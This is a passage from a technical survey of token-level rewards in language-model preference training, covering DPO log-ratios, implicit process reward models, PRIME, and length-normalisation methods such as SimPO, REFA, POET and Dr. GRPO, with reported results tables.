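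Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any token reward up to shaping, but a finite dataset may not determine the log-ratios uniquely. If the data contained "aa" and "ba" but neither "ab" nor "bb", log-ratios of 0.400 and 0.646 for "aa" would fit just as well as the correct ones. The two solutions differ in the probability they assign to responses missing from the training data.

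### Tests on summaries

To see whether training finds sensible token scores, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level position to a management one, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The altered salary and job level stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The second error was visible even though it came after the first. They show similar pictures for two more posts, with a "busted knee" and an iPhone as the inserted errors.

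These pictures show that training on whole-response labels can produce log-ratios that react to a local error. Three hand-edited summaries are too few to show how often this happens, and Rafailov and colleagues call the result qualitative. The inserted errors were obvious, so the pictures show little about how the log-ratios react to the subtler faults that distinguish two ordinary responses.

Their second test used search. By the telescoping argument, the rewards of the next K tokens, their β log π_ref terms and the soft value of the resulting state add up to a constant plus β times the log-probability of those tokens under the optimal policy. Searching for high reward is therefore the same as searching for probable text. Beam search does this by keeping the k most probable partial responses at each step. GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-preferred one on 256 held-out posts, and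 using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points.

With more than five beams, summaries became extremely long and win rates fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, is known to prefer longer text. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which search exploits errors in the learned reward. The formula alone does not predict longer summaries, because log-probabilities are never positive and adding a token therefore cannot raise the total. The gain at five beams supports the view that text with a higher probability under a DPO policy tends to be better, but it is weak evidence about individual tokens because the judge saw only finished summaries.

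### Why likelihoods fall during training

DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen responses. The loss depends only on the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the probabilities of both can fall while the gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues explain why we should expect a fall. As in the derivation of TDPO, the average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence. It is 0 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and must be negative once they differ. In the two-token example, the reference model writes all four responses equally often, and their log-ratios sum to about −0.454 on average, even though the policy has become much better.

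This argument applies to typical responses of the reference model, which may not be the chosen ones. However, developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio should fall too. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues say could cause overfitting. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the average for the chosen responses stayed above zero.

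Under the same identity, the summed score tends to drift as a response gets longer, in a direction that depends on which model the text resembles. Text typical of the reference model loses a little implicit reward per token on average, while text sampled from the trained policy gains some, because the average for that text is β KL( π ‖ π_ref ), which is never negative.

### Token rewards from outcome labels

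In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, but developers also want to know which steps led to it. A process reward model scores those steps, and its training data usually needs a label for each one. Automatic labelling takes a lot of compute, because with ten steps and eight sampled continuations per step, every problem requires 80 extra solutions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a log-ratio on final outcomes instead. They call the result an implicit process reward model. Let R(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and let l be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The cross-entropy version of their loss is

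L = −[ l log σ(R(y)) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(R(y))) ].

This loss doesn't require pairs, so it can use a problem for which every sampled answer is wrong. However, without pairs, the start value no longer cancels. The average of exp(R / β) over the reference model's responses equals 1 regardless of training. So if the reference model always solves an easy problem, R cannot be positive for all its solutions, even though every label is 1.

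After training, the score of a partial solution is the sum of its log-ratios so far. Yuan and colleagues prove that this sum equals

β log E[ exp(R(y) / β) ],

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations of the partial solution. A step's reward is the change in this quantity. The result lies between the average of R over the continuations, which it approaches for large β, and the maximum, which it approaches as β shrinks. Yuan and colleagues argue that averages underrate steps when a weak model rarely finishes the solution correctly, that maxima overrate them, and that an intermediate value may do better. The identity holds for any two language models, though, so it guarantees consistency with the learned score R and says nothing about whether R is right.

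They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a reward model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Three models generated solutions to the MATH-500 test problems, and the reward model picked one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions, judging each by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows the average accuracy of this best-of-N selection for four losses that use the same log-ratio. The last column gives the trained reward model's accuracy when it solves the problems itself.

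| Training loss | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | Accuracy as a policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama's own log-probabilities) | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

Yuan and colleagues' own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling continuations, reached 47.8% on the same data and needed 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy model. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model did not improve it, although Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels were noisy. The baseline in the first row, Llama's probabilities without any reward training or reference model, came within five points of the best result, so Llama had part of the selection ability before reward training.

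The last column fits poorly with the theory. A policy whose log-ratio is R is optimal for R, so if R measured correctness accurately on all responses, the trained model should solve more problems than before. With DPO, accuracy instead dropped from 45.2% to 25.8%, probably because R ranks responses like those in the training data well but ranks many others incorrectly.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total score of a finished solution, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of its parts, and these scores may reward formatting that happens to accompany correct answers. Their method keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every prefix of a solution, with the final outcome as the label. This label is a one-sample estimate of the chance of success from that point. Because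 the summed log-ratio grows in size with prefix length, they divide it by the number of tokens before applying the loss.

On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised best-of-N accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 26.3% for the implicit process reward model, and brought a larger improvement in locating faulty steps. The labels still depend on the policy that wrote the solutions, because one model may fail to complete a prefix that another usually completes correctly.

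### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text it was trained on. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, address this with PRIME, which keeps training the implicit process reward model on the policy's latest solutions. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all begin as copies of one model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each iteration then has five steps:

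1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, four in the main experiments.
2. A program checks the outcomes, and problems that are too easy or too hard drop out.
3. The reward model and the reference model supply a log-ratio for every token.
4. The cross-entropy loss updates the reward model on the new solutions and outcomes.
5. PPO's clipped loss updates the policy, using an advantage that combines the outcome with the log-ratios from the current token onwards.

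PRIME, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. It reached the same training reward as outcome-only training in 40% of the steps. Although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, PRIME was still about twice as fast overall.

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then froze it. Its accuracy started high but fell as the policy changed, while the reward models they kept updating improved. An updated copy of the initial policy gave better results than an updated version of the pre-trained reward model, perhaps because the copy had learned only from the current policy's solutions.

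These gains need not come from credit for individual tokens. With a discount factor of 1, the log-ratios from token t to the end add up to R(y) minus the sum before t. That earlier sum depends only on text already written, so subtracting it does not change the expected policy gradient, though it can reduce its noise. On average, the log-ratios therefore have the same effect as adding R(y) to the final outcome. One of Cui and colleagues' comparisons fits this reading. Performance was much worse than with the full log-ratios when they used the reward model only to estimate values, which subtracts the earlier sum but leaves out R(y).

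PRIME also affects solution length through the baseline it subtracts from each token's log-ratio. This baseline is the average implicit reward in the other solutions to the same problem. Without discounting, a token's return includes the subtraction once for every remaining token, so a positive baseline penalises long solutions and a negative one favours them.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME's cross-entropy loss suits only outcomes that are either right or wrong. In its experiments on agents that act over several turns, rewarding single tokens worked less well than rewarding whole steps, possibly because token-level rewards add noise.

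### Reward model and policy with the same origin

In PRIME, the reward model and the policy start from the same weights and learn from the same solutions and labels. Zhong and colleagues' Reinforced Token Optimization uses a DPO model's log-ratios as token rewards for PPO, and the DPO model and the policy can also share a starting model and data. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) ask how useful a token reward is when this sharing means it brings no outside information.

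Suppose a student is trained to maximise the total of log( π_e / π_old ), where π_e is the teacher policy that supplies the log-ratios and π_old is the policy before training. With perfect optimisation and a KL penalty of weight 1, the student would only reproduce the teacher, because its best policy is π_old × exp( log( π_e / π_old ) ) = π_e. A smaller penalty exaggerates the teacher's changes to π_old, and a larger one shrinks them. Any benefit over the teacher must therefore come from this rescaling or from differences in how training proceeds.

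Chen and colleagues train in two stages. First, they update the teacher many times, with little constraint, on a fixed batch of solutions to 1,000 problems. Then they return to the original policy and train it briefly with the teacher's log-ratios as token rewards, using PPO's clipping to limit the change. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B on three sets of competition problems.

| Policy | Average accuracy (%) | KL divergence from the base model |
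|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.9 | 0 |
| Teacher, first batch | 73.8 | 0.041 |
| Student, first batch | 71.1 | 0.010 |
| Teacher trained on to a second batch, no student | 74.0 | 0.054 |
| Student, second batch | 73.6 | 0.026 |
| Student, third batch | 76.4 | 0.037 |

After two batches, the student was about as accurate as the policy trained without distillation, with half the divergence. Much of the teacher's drift evidently did not improve accuracy. The student continued to improve in the third batch, but training without distillation ended after the second, so the table does not show how accurate that policy would have become with a third.

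The student could also outperform its teacher. On one problem set, a teacher trained with β = 0.01 scored 61.0% and its student 65.1%. The advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues lowered β to 0.001, which raised the teacher to 67.6% and left the student at about the same level. The first teacher had not learned all it could from the data. The student's lead also depended on keeping π_old fixed in the log-ratio. When they replaced π_old with the student's current probabilities, the reward shrank as the student approached the teacher, and accuracy settled at about 61%. They had used this problem set to select models, so the margins may be inflated.

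A log-ratio computed from a poor policy can still be a useful reward. Chen and colleagues trained a teacher with a loss that first damaged it and then let it partly recover, to an average of 36.4% across five problem sets, compared with 68.5% for the base model. When they used the log-ratio between the partly recovered teacher and an earlier, damaged checkpoint as the reward, the student reached 71.1%. The result was sensitive to the choice of checkpoint, and using one taken 20 steps later brought the student below the base model on the set used for selection. They have no theoretical explanation for when this works.

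A token reward can give the policy new information when it comes from a different model. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) describes a method that takes the log-ratio of a small model's token probabilities after reinforcement learning to those before it, and uses this as a dense reward for a larger model. The larger model then benefits from the small model's training.

The form of the log-ratio causes problems in either setting. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that a rise from 0.08 to 0.8 and a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 both give a log-ratio of log 10, although in the second case neither model is likely to write the token. Training on such improbable tokens can hinder learning despite their large rewards. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that the largest coefficients at the start of training tended to fall on differences in style, such as another wording of the same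 mathematical idea.

Length can enter the reward in the same way. In their fourth batch, Chen and colleagues used as the reward the log-ratio between their latest teacher and the student from the first batch, which wrote shorter solutions. Accuracy rose to 79.3%, and the solutions became much longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward pushed the policy away from the weaker model's brevity as well as its mistakes.

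## Length normalisation: averaging token rewards instead of summing them

Suppose one response has ten tokens with a reward of 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with a reward of 0.9 each. The long response scores higher if the rewards are summed (5.0 against 3.6) but lower if they are averaged (0.5 against 0.9). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers the long response is 80% with sums and 40% with averages.

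Summing token rewards means a response can score higher by containing more tokens, whereas averaging scores it on its reward per token. Averaging also prevents a constant added to every token's reward from affecting comparisons between responses. In a summed score, such a constant can encode a preference for length.

### Four aggregation functions

An aggregation function is the rule that turns token rewards into one response score. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* compares summation with three alternatives. Its reward network gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, so extra tokens can only raise the sum. For a response with token rewards r₁ to r_T, the functions are:

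- **Sum:** Σₜ rₜ
- **Average:** (C / T) Σₜ rₜ
- **Soft maximum:** C β log Σₜ exp(rₜ / β)
- **Soft minimum:** −C β log Σₜ exp(−rₜ / β)

C is the mean length of the responses in the comparison. It puts the averages on the same scale as the sums, which saves retuning the training settings. Here β is a temperature, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. As β approaches 0, the soft maximum approaches C times the highest token reward and the soft minimum approaches C times the lowest. The experiments used β = 2, which gives these scores for the two responses above:

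| Aggregation function | Ten tokens at 0.5 | Four tokens at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Soft maximum | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Soft minimum | −28.7 | −13.1 |

The researchers describe the soft minimum as unaffected by length, but their formula contradicts this. If all T tokens have the same reward r, the soft maximum is C(r + β log T) and the soft minimum is C(r − β log T). With β = 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, a response 1.65 times as long as another always has the higher soft maximum and the lower soft minimum.

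They tested the functions on two collections of news articles. The reward network learned to rank three sampled summaries of each article by Meteor score, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary. A second network then learned to reproduce the reference summaries, with its loss weighted by the token rewards. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures the words a summary shares with the reference.

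| Aggregation function | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |
| None (ordinary supervised training) | 38.88 | 31.79 |

Averaging scored 0.24 and 0.35 points higher than summation. The scores varied little over three runs, so the difference is probably real, but it is small and now mainly of historical interest. Both networks were T5-small, which is far smaller than the models now in use, and no person judged the summaries used to train the reward. Length could also have little effect under this method, because the weights in each summary add up to 1 and the second network copied references of a given length, so a reward that grew with length could not make it write more.

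In a separate task, the researchers generated five-token prompts for text classifiers. Because every prompt had the same length, averaging and summing were equivalent, and the soft maximum's length term cancelled. The soft maximum scored slightly higher than the average on two datasets and lower on a third, but these differences were within the variation between runs. The researchers had expected the soft maximum to suit this task because one key word can make a prompt work.

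### Dividing a final-token score by length

Dividing a final-token reward model's score by the number of tokens in the same way gives an arbitrary result, because training determines these scores only up to a constant for each prompt.

If a 100-token response scores 2 and a 40-token response scores 1, dividing each score by its response's length gives 0.020 and 0.025, so the short response wins. Subtracting 10 from both scores doesn't change the preferences the reward model predicts, but division now gives −0.080 and −0.225, so the long response wins. Subtracting more than a third of a point from both scores is enough to reverse the order.

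Dividing a negative score by a larger length brings it closer to zero, so if every candidate in a best-of-N sample has a negative score, division favours the long ones. Shifting all scores so that a set of demonstrations averages 0, as the InstructGPT developers did, does not help, because it sets one constant for the whole model, while the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

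When token rewards are summed, adding the same constant to every response's total doesn't change the differences between responses. When they are averaged, the same is true of a constant added to every token's reward. A final-token score is like a sum in that the same constant can be added to every response's score without changing the differences. Dividing the score by length also divides that constant, so its effect then depends on the length of the response.

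Log-probabilities don't have this problem because their zero point is fixed. A log-probability of 0 means the model is certain of the token, and adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. The log-ratio between a policy and a reference model also has a fixed zero point, where both models assign the token the same probability.

The average still depends on where the reward's zero lies. Extra text on which the two models agree adds zeros, which move the average toward zero. In DPO's derivation, the reward also includes the prompt's normalising term, β log Z(x). This term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but it would not cancel if it were divided by two different lengths. Methods that normalise DPO therefore divide only the log-ratio, which gives a new score that the original derivation does not justify.

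Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, weight tokens unequally without averaging. They prompt a language model to judge which response is better and derive each token's weight from the model's attention to it. The weights in a response add up to 1, but the loss multiplies them by the response's length, so their total equals the number of tokens, as in DPO. The term β log Z(x) then cancels as before.

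### Preference optimisation with average log-probabilities

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduce a method of the same name that drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log-probability as the score. With |y| for the number of tokens in y, the score and the loss are

s(y) = (β / |y|) log π(y | x),

L = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − γ ).

The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected one's by 0.5 before the modelled preference probability reaches 50%. As the margin increased, the trained model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the quality of its responses rose and then fell.

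Meng and colleagues give two reasons for averaging. First, every token lowers a summed log-probability, so 300 tokens that average −0.8 sum to −240, while 200 tokens that average −1 sum to −200. When the chosen response is the longer one, training on sums must inflate its token probabilities until its sum is higher than the shorter response's. Second, the average is close to the quantity that guides generation, while DPO trains a log-ratio. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by log-ratio, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability.

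Meng and colleagues tested each part of the method on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges responses against its own. The length-controlled win rate in the table adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for longer responses. "Base" is a model they fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" is a public chat model.

| Method | Mistral Base (%) | Mistral Instruct (%) |
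|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without normalisation, the models wrote long, repetitive text. Their average log-probability on held-out responses also rose steeply with length. The rank correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO.

The ablation shows that SimPO needs to divide by length, but not that DPO does. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with every token, so much of the length effect cancels. Meng and colleagues call this implicit length normalisation. They also warn that the correlations do not predict how long a model's responses will be, since DPO's were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

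Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, keep the reference model and divide DPO's log-ratio by length:

s(y) = (β / |y|) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

One reason given for length-normalising DPO is that the log-ratio varies more widely in longer responses. Length-normalised DPO is equivalent to SimPO with a separate margin for each pair. This margin is β times the reference model's average log-probability for the chosen response minus its average for the rejected one, so it is larger when the reference model already favoured the chosen response and smaller when it did not. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this could make the method less sensitive to wrong labels.

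They trained Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety and helpfulness data and tested it on another, with a separate reward model as the judge. The table gives the best run of each method after a wide search over training settings.

| Measure | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 1.6 | 0.3% higher | 2.7% higher |
| Mean length (tokens) | 119.8 | 15.9% lower | 22.9% lower |
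| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | 26.0% lower | 20.7% lower |

With the best settings for each method, models trained with the three methods produced responses of about the same quality, but normalisation made the responses shorter. With worse settings, DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while the performance of the normalised methods dropped less. A developer who can do only a few runs is therefore more likely to get a good model with normalisation, even if it barely improves the best achievable model.

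Values of β are larger in normalised methods because they are on a different scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts an ordinary β to this scale by multiplying it by a typical response length, so 0.05 becomes 5 if that length is 100 tokens and 25 if it is 500. The two losses are then identical for a pair in which both responses have the typical length.

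For other pairs, normalisation also changes how strongly training affects each token. The gradient on a token's log-ratio has size β(1 − p) / |y|, where p is the modelled preference probability and |y| is the response's length in tokens. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the gradient is four times as large for each chosen token as for each rejected token.

### An informal derivation

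Ordinary DPO follows from an objective for the policy and a model of how annotators choose. In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi (2024) gives a looser argument for the normalised loss, for data in which a language model picked the preferred responses. Because such judges tend to favour long text, Malladi writes the judge's reward as |y| r\*(x, y), where r\* is the quality training should target, and sets r\* to the policy's average log-probability. Putting r\* into the logistic function gives SimPO's loss without the margin.

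Malladi says that the argument works backwards from the idea of length normalisation and that r\* is not guaranteed to follow the Bradley–Terry model. The equation for the judge also needs correcting, because log-probabilities are never positive and the judge's reward as written would fall with length. Adding a large enough constant to r\* makes the reward rise with length, and the constant cancels when the loss compares two averages.

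Whether averaging works depends largely on whether length multiplies quality. If the judge instead adds a fixed bonus per token to a quality score q, dividing by length turns the bonus into a harmless constant but also turns q into q / |y|. The shorter of two equally good responses with a positive q then scores higher. Malladi urges more caution when correcting human preferences than when correcting a model's, and notes that in helpful responses length may partly reflect useful information.

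### Later comparisons with standard DPO

Several developers have adopted the normalised loss. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, reports that length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, while DPO and SimPO did not. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the normalised loss with β = 5 in its experiments on OLMo 2, an open model. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the same loss and β, arguing that summed rewards let length contribute to the gap between two responses.

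The adoption of length normalisation is weak evidence that dividing by length itself helps. Two studies compare DPO with and without this division. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, searched over training settings for both losses, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) trained three models and measured their win rates on the original AlpacaEval.

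| Study | Model and measure | DPO | Length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus 1.5* | Apertus 8B, average of 16 benchmarks | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Mistral 7B Instruct, AlpacaEval | 94.66 | 93.03 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval | 91.67 | 91.25 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | OLMo 7B, AlpacaEval | 79.63 | 78.43 |

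More tuning does not explain the gain for Apertus, because the developers tried 60 configurations of standard DPO and only 22 of the normalised loss. The normalised loss was also more sensitive to its settings. The ten best standard runs had very similar averages, whereas 6 of the first 16 normalised runs failed to improve on the starting checkpoint. The best normalised run used β = 25, which for responses of 500 tokens corresponds to 0.05, the best value for standard DPO.

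The best normalised run was better than the best standard run at following precise instructions and avoiding toxic text, but it scored lower on AlpacaEval (30.2 compared with 37.7). The strength of the KL constraint could account for this difference, which may have little to do with length. Normalised runs with a weaker constraint (a smaller β) scored up to 44.1 on AlpacaEval, though their averages across the benchmarks were lower.

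The small losses in the other three rows are in raw win rates, which do not adjust for length, so a method that shortens responses can score lower even if its responses are no worse. Adding a regularisation term to the normalised loss raised all three scores, and the OLMo model then scored higher than DPO.

SimPO's results have proved harder to reproduce. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) also removed the length normalisation from SimPO, but its trained Mistral 7B Instruct model reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.5%, far above the 19.1% in Meng and colleagues' ablation and close to their 32.1% for the full method. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 42.4% without normalisation, against 44.7% for the full method in Meng and colleagues' tests. The large drop without normalisation therefore seems to depend on the training settings. In *Mechanistic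 Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), SimPO scored below DPO on SmolLM 3B (4.59 against 4.70) but above it on Llama 3.2 3B (6.62 against 6.45).

The results support length normalisation as a sensible option for DPO, but the gains depend on the model, the settings and the benchmark. They do not show that averaging token rewards generally produces better models than summing them.

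### Useful text that lowers the average

A new token raises the sum if its reward is positive, but raises the average only if its reward exceeds the average so far. Suppose four tokens with rewards of 0.9 each give a correct answer, and six more with rewards of 0.5 each add a helpful explanation. The sum rises from 3.6 to 6.6, but the average falls from 0.9 to 0.66, so a model that maximises the average would leave out the explanation.

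Averaging also fits awkwardly with the token-level MDP. Each token contributes its reward divided by the final length, which is unknown when the policy picks the token, and every later token changes the contribution of all the earlier ones. Malladi points to reinforcement learning methods that maximise average instead of total reward, but these are used mainly for tasks that continue indefinitely, whereas a response ends where the policy chooses to end it.

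### Controlling the end-of-sequence token

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that length normalisation without a reference model creates an incentive to shorten bad responses. Language models tend to predict later words with more certainty, because the earlier words narrow down what can follow. On UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, the average log-probability per token rose with response length under both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. SimPO's loss lowers the average log-probability of rejected responses. Shorter responses have a lower average, so a model could reduce the loss by ending poor responses early, without learning what was wrong with them. Gupta and colleagues call this the URSLA shortcut.

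The rising curve is good evidence for the first step of this argument, but not for the last. Training cannot shorten the responses in a preference dataset. It can only change the probabilities of their tokens. Lowering the probability of a rejected token frees some probability for its alternatives, including the end-of-sequence token, so the shortcut is possible. Gupta and colleagues report that SimPO's responses tended to be terse, and Ahrabian and colleagues also found them shorter than DPO's. In other tests, however, SimPO's responses were as long as DPO's or longer, so it remains unproven that trained models take the shortcut.

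REFA counters the incentive with a penalty on stopping early. For each response y to a prompt, it adds to the loss

λ P(end of sequence at position |y|) × max(0, L_max − |y|),

where L_max is the length of the longest response to that prompt. If the longest response has 400 tokens and another ends after 150, the penalty is 250λ times the probability of ending there. The longest response gets no penalty.

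Another term, −λ log P(end of sequence at position |y|), raises the probability of stopping where the training responses stop and leads to shorter output. A further term takes a token budget b, penalises the average probability of ending before b and rewards the average probability of ending after it. As λ grew, average response length moved towards the budget. At high values of λ response quality fell, and a single budget for all prompts sometimes produced a mixture of two typical lengths.

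On AlpacaEval 2, REFA's main version had a length-controlled win rate of 25.6% with Llama 3 Base, compared with 22.0% for SimPO, and 22.8% compared with 21.5% with Mistral Base. These gains can't be attributed to the end-token penalty alone, because REFA also compares several good and bad responses instead of just two. There is better evidence from varying only λ, where a moderate penalty lengthened the Mistral model's responses and raised its win rate. On chat models, REFA scored 49.7% against SimPO's 44.7% with Llama 3, but only 32.5% against 32.1% with Mistral. Gupta and colleagues took both of these SimPO figures from Meng and colleagues, who had labelled the training pairs with a different reward model.

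### Cutting both responses to the same length

A developer can also remove the difference in length from the data. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. Because the two responses then have equal length, a constant added to every token's reward cancels out, as in TBPO.

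The main reason for comparing openings is to give more weight to the start of a response, where the model is least certain and an error can affect everything that follows. Comparing two openings provably leads to the same optimal policy as comparing full responses if each opening is scored by its rewards so far plus the optimal value of the state it reaches. By the telescoping argument, the log-ratios summed over the opening equal this score, apart from the start value that both responses share. But the proof assumes labels that rank the openings, and preference datasets rank only finished responses.

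POET reuses the original labels, so Xiao and colleagues checked how often they still hold. They had a model complete each truncated response, then used a reward model to compare the result with the other response in the pair, which had not been truncated. The ranking matched the original label in 91.4%, 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in three datasets.

| Model | Method | Win rate without POET (%) | Win rate with POET (%) | Change in response length |
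|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | DPO | 12.9 | 24.7 | −11% |
| Mistral Base | SimPO | 20.0 | 24.2 | +9% |
| Llama 3 Base | DPO | 16.9 | 28.4 | −15% |
| Llama 3 Base | SimPO | 28.0 | 33.8 | +11% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | DPO | 65.9 | 70.4 | −19% |

The win rates in the table are length-controlled. For the last row, the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions whose scores are not corrected for length, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. These drops could be due to judges favouring long text or to content missing from the answers.

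Equal length matters more than brevity. When Xiao and colleagues cut each response to half of its own length, DPO on Mistral Base reached only 17.2%. An earlier method, SamPO, scores the same number of tokens from both responses but picks them at random instead of focusing on the openings. It raised DPO to 22.4%, compared with 24.7% for POET, so equal length accounts for most of POET's gain. SamPO did not improve SimPO, which already normalises for length, but POET raised it from 20.0% to 24.2%. The focus on openings is the more likely cause of that improvement.

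POET lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points on the dataset where 93.8% of rankings survived truncation. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the labels that truncation made wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because POET helped both methods on the dataset where only 91.4% survived. They also found that POET did better on datasets with a larger difference in quality between the two responses.

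How well POET works also depends on the task. On prompts that request harmful content, the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses, and POET raised DPO-trained Mistral's share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1%. Xiao and colleagues warn against using it where the decisive token comes last, as in a mathematics problem. Truncation also keeps the shorter response's end-of-sequence token but removes the longer one's, so the loss provides no information about where the longer response should have ended.

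### Dividing the policy loss by length

The methods so far normalise a score that decides which response is better. Some reinforcement learning algorithms leave the score alone and divide the policy's loss by length, which is a different operation. In GRPO, response i has a single advantage Aᵢ, its normalised score within the group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) writes out the objective, which without its clipping rule is

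J = (1 / G) Σᵢ (1 / |yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ,

where G is the number of responses and ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The factor 1 / |yᵢ| gives each token in a 100-token response four times the weight of a token in a 400-token response.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this factor biases training. It makes training reinforce each token more strongly in short correct answers and penalise each token less in long wrong ones, which favours brevity when the answer is right and length when it is wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote increasingly long responses during training. The researchers suggest that the bias may have contributed to this growth, alongside any real benefit of longer reasoning. They also found the same division by length in several open-source versions of PPO,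 although PPO's objective does not contain it.

Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by response length. It also removes the division of advantages by their standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always gets right or wrong. With these changes, the update again follows REINFORCE, in which every token receives the full advantage.

The bias is another form of the problem with dividing a final-token score. Without clipping, dividing a response's loss by its length has the same effect on the update as dividing its advantage by that length. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score when it computes the advantage, so the mean acts as the arbitrary zero. Division therefore favours short responses among those that score above the mean and long responses among those that score below it.

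*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some support for this account. It compared two versions of a simpler training method, and the one trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer responses than the one trained only on right answers. The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers to each update roughly balance, but should be larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

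Measured lengths are consistent with a modest effect. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens early in GRPO training and 295 later, while correct answers stayed at 212, though the test covered only 100 problems. The gap between right and wrong answers does not itself measure the bias, because wrong answers were already longer at the earlier point and harder problems tend to produce both more text and more errors.

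Another algorithm, DAPO, divides the summed loss of the whole group by the group's total number of tokens. Every token in the group then has equal weight, so a long response has more influence than a short one. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether GRPO's length bias explained the paper's results on training with only right or only wrong answers. The performance trends stayed the same with the unbiased version of the loss.

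## Training experiments that compare sequence, segment and token rewards

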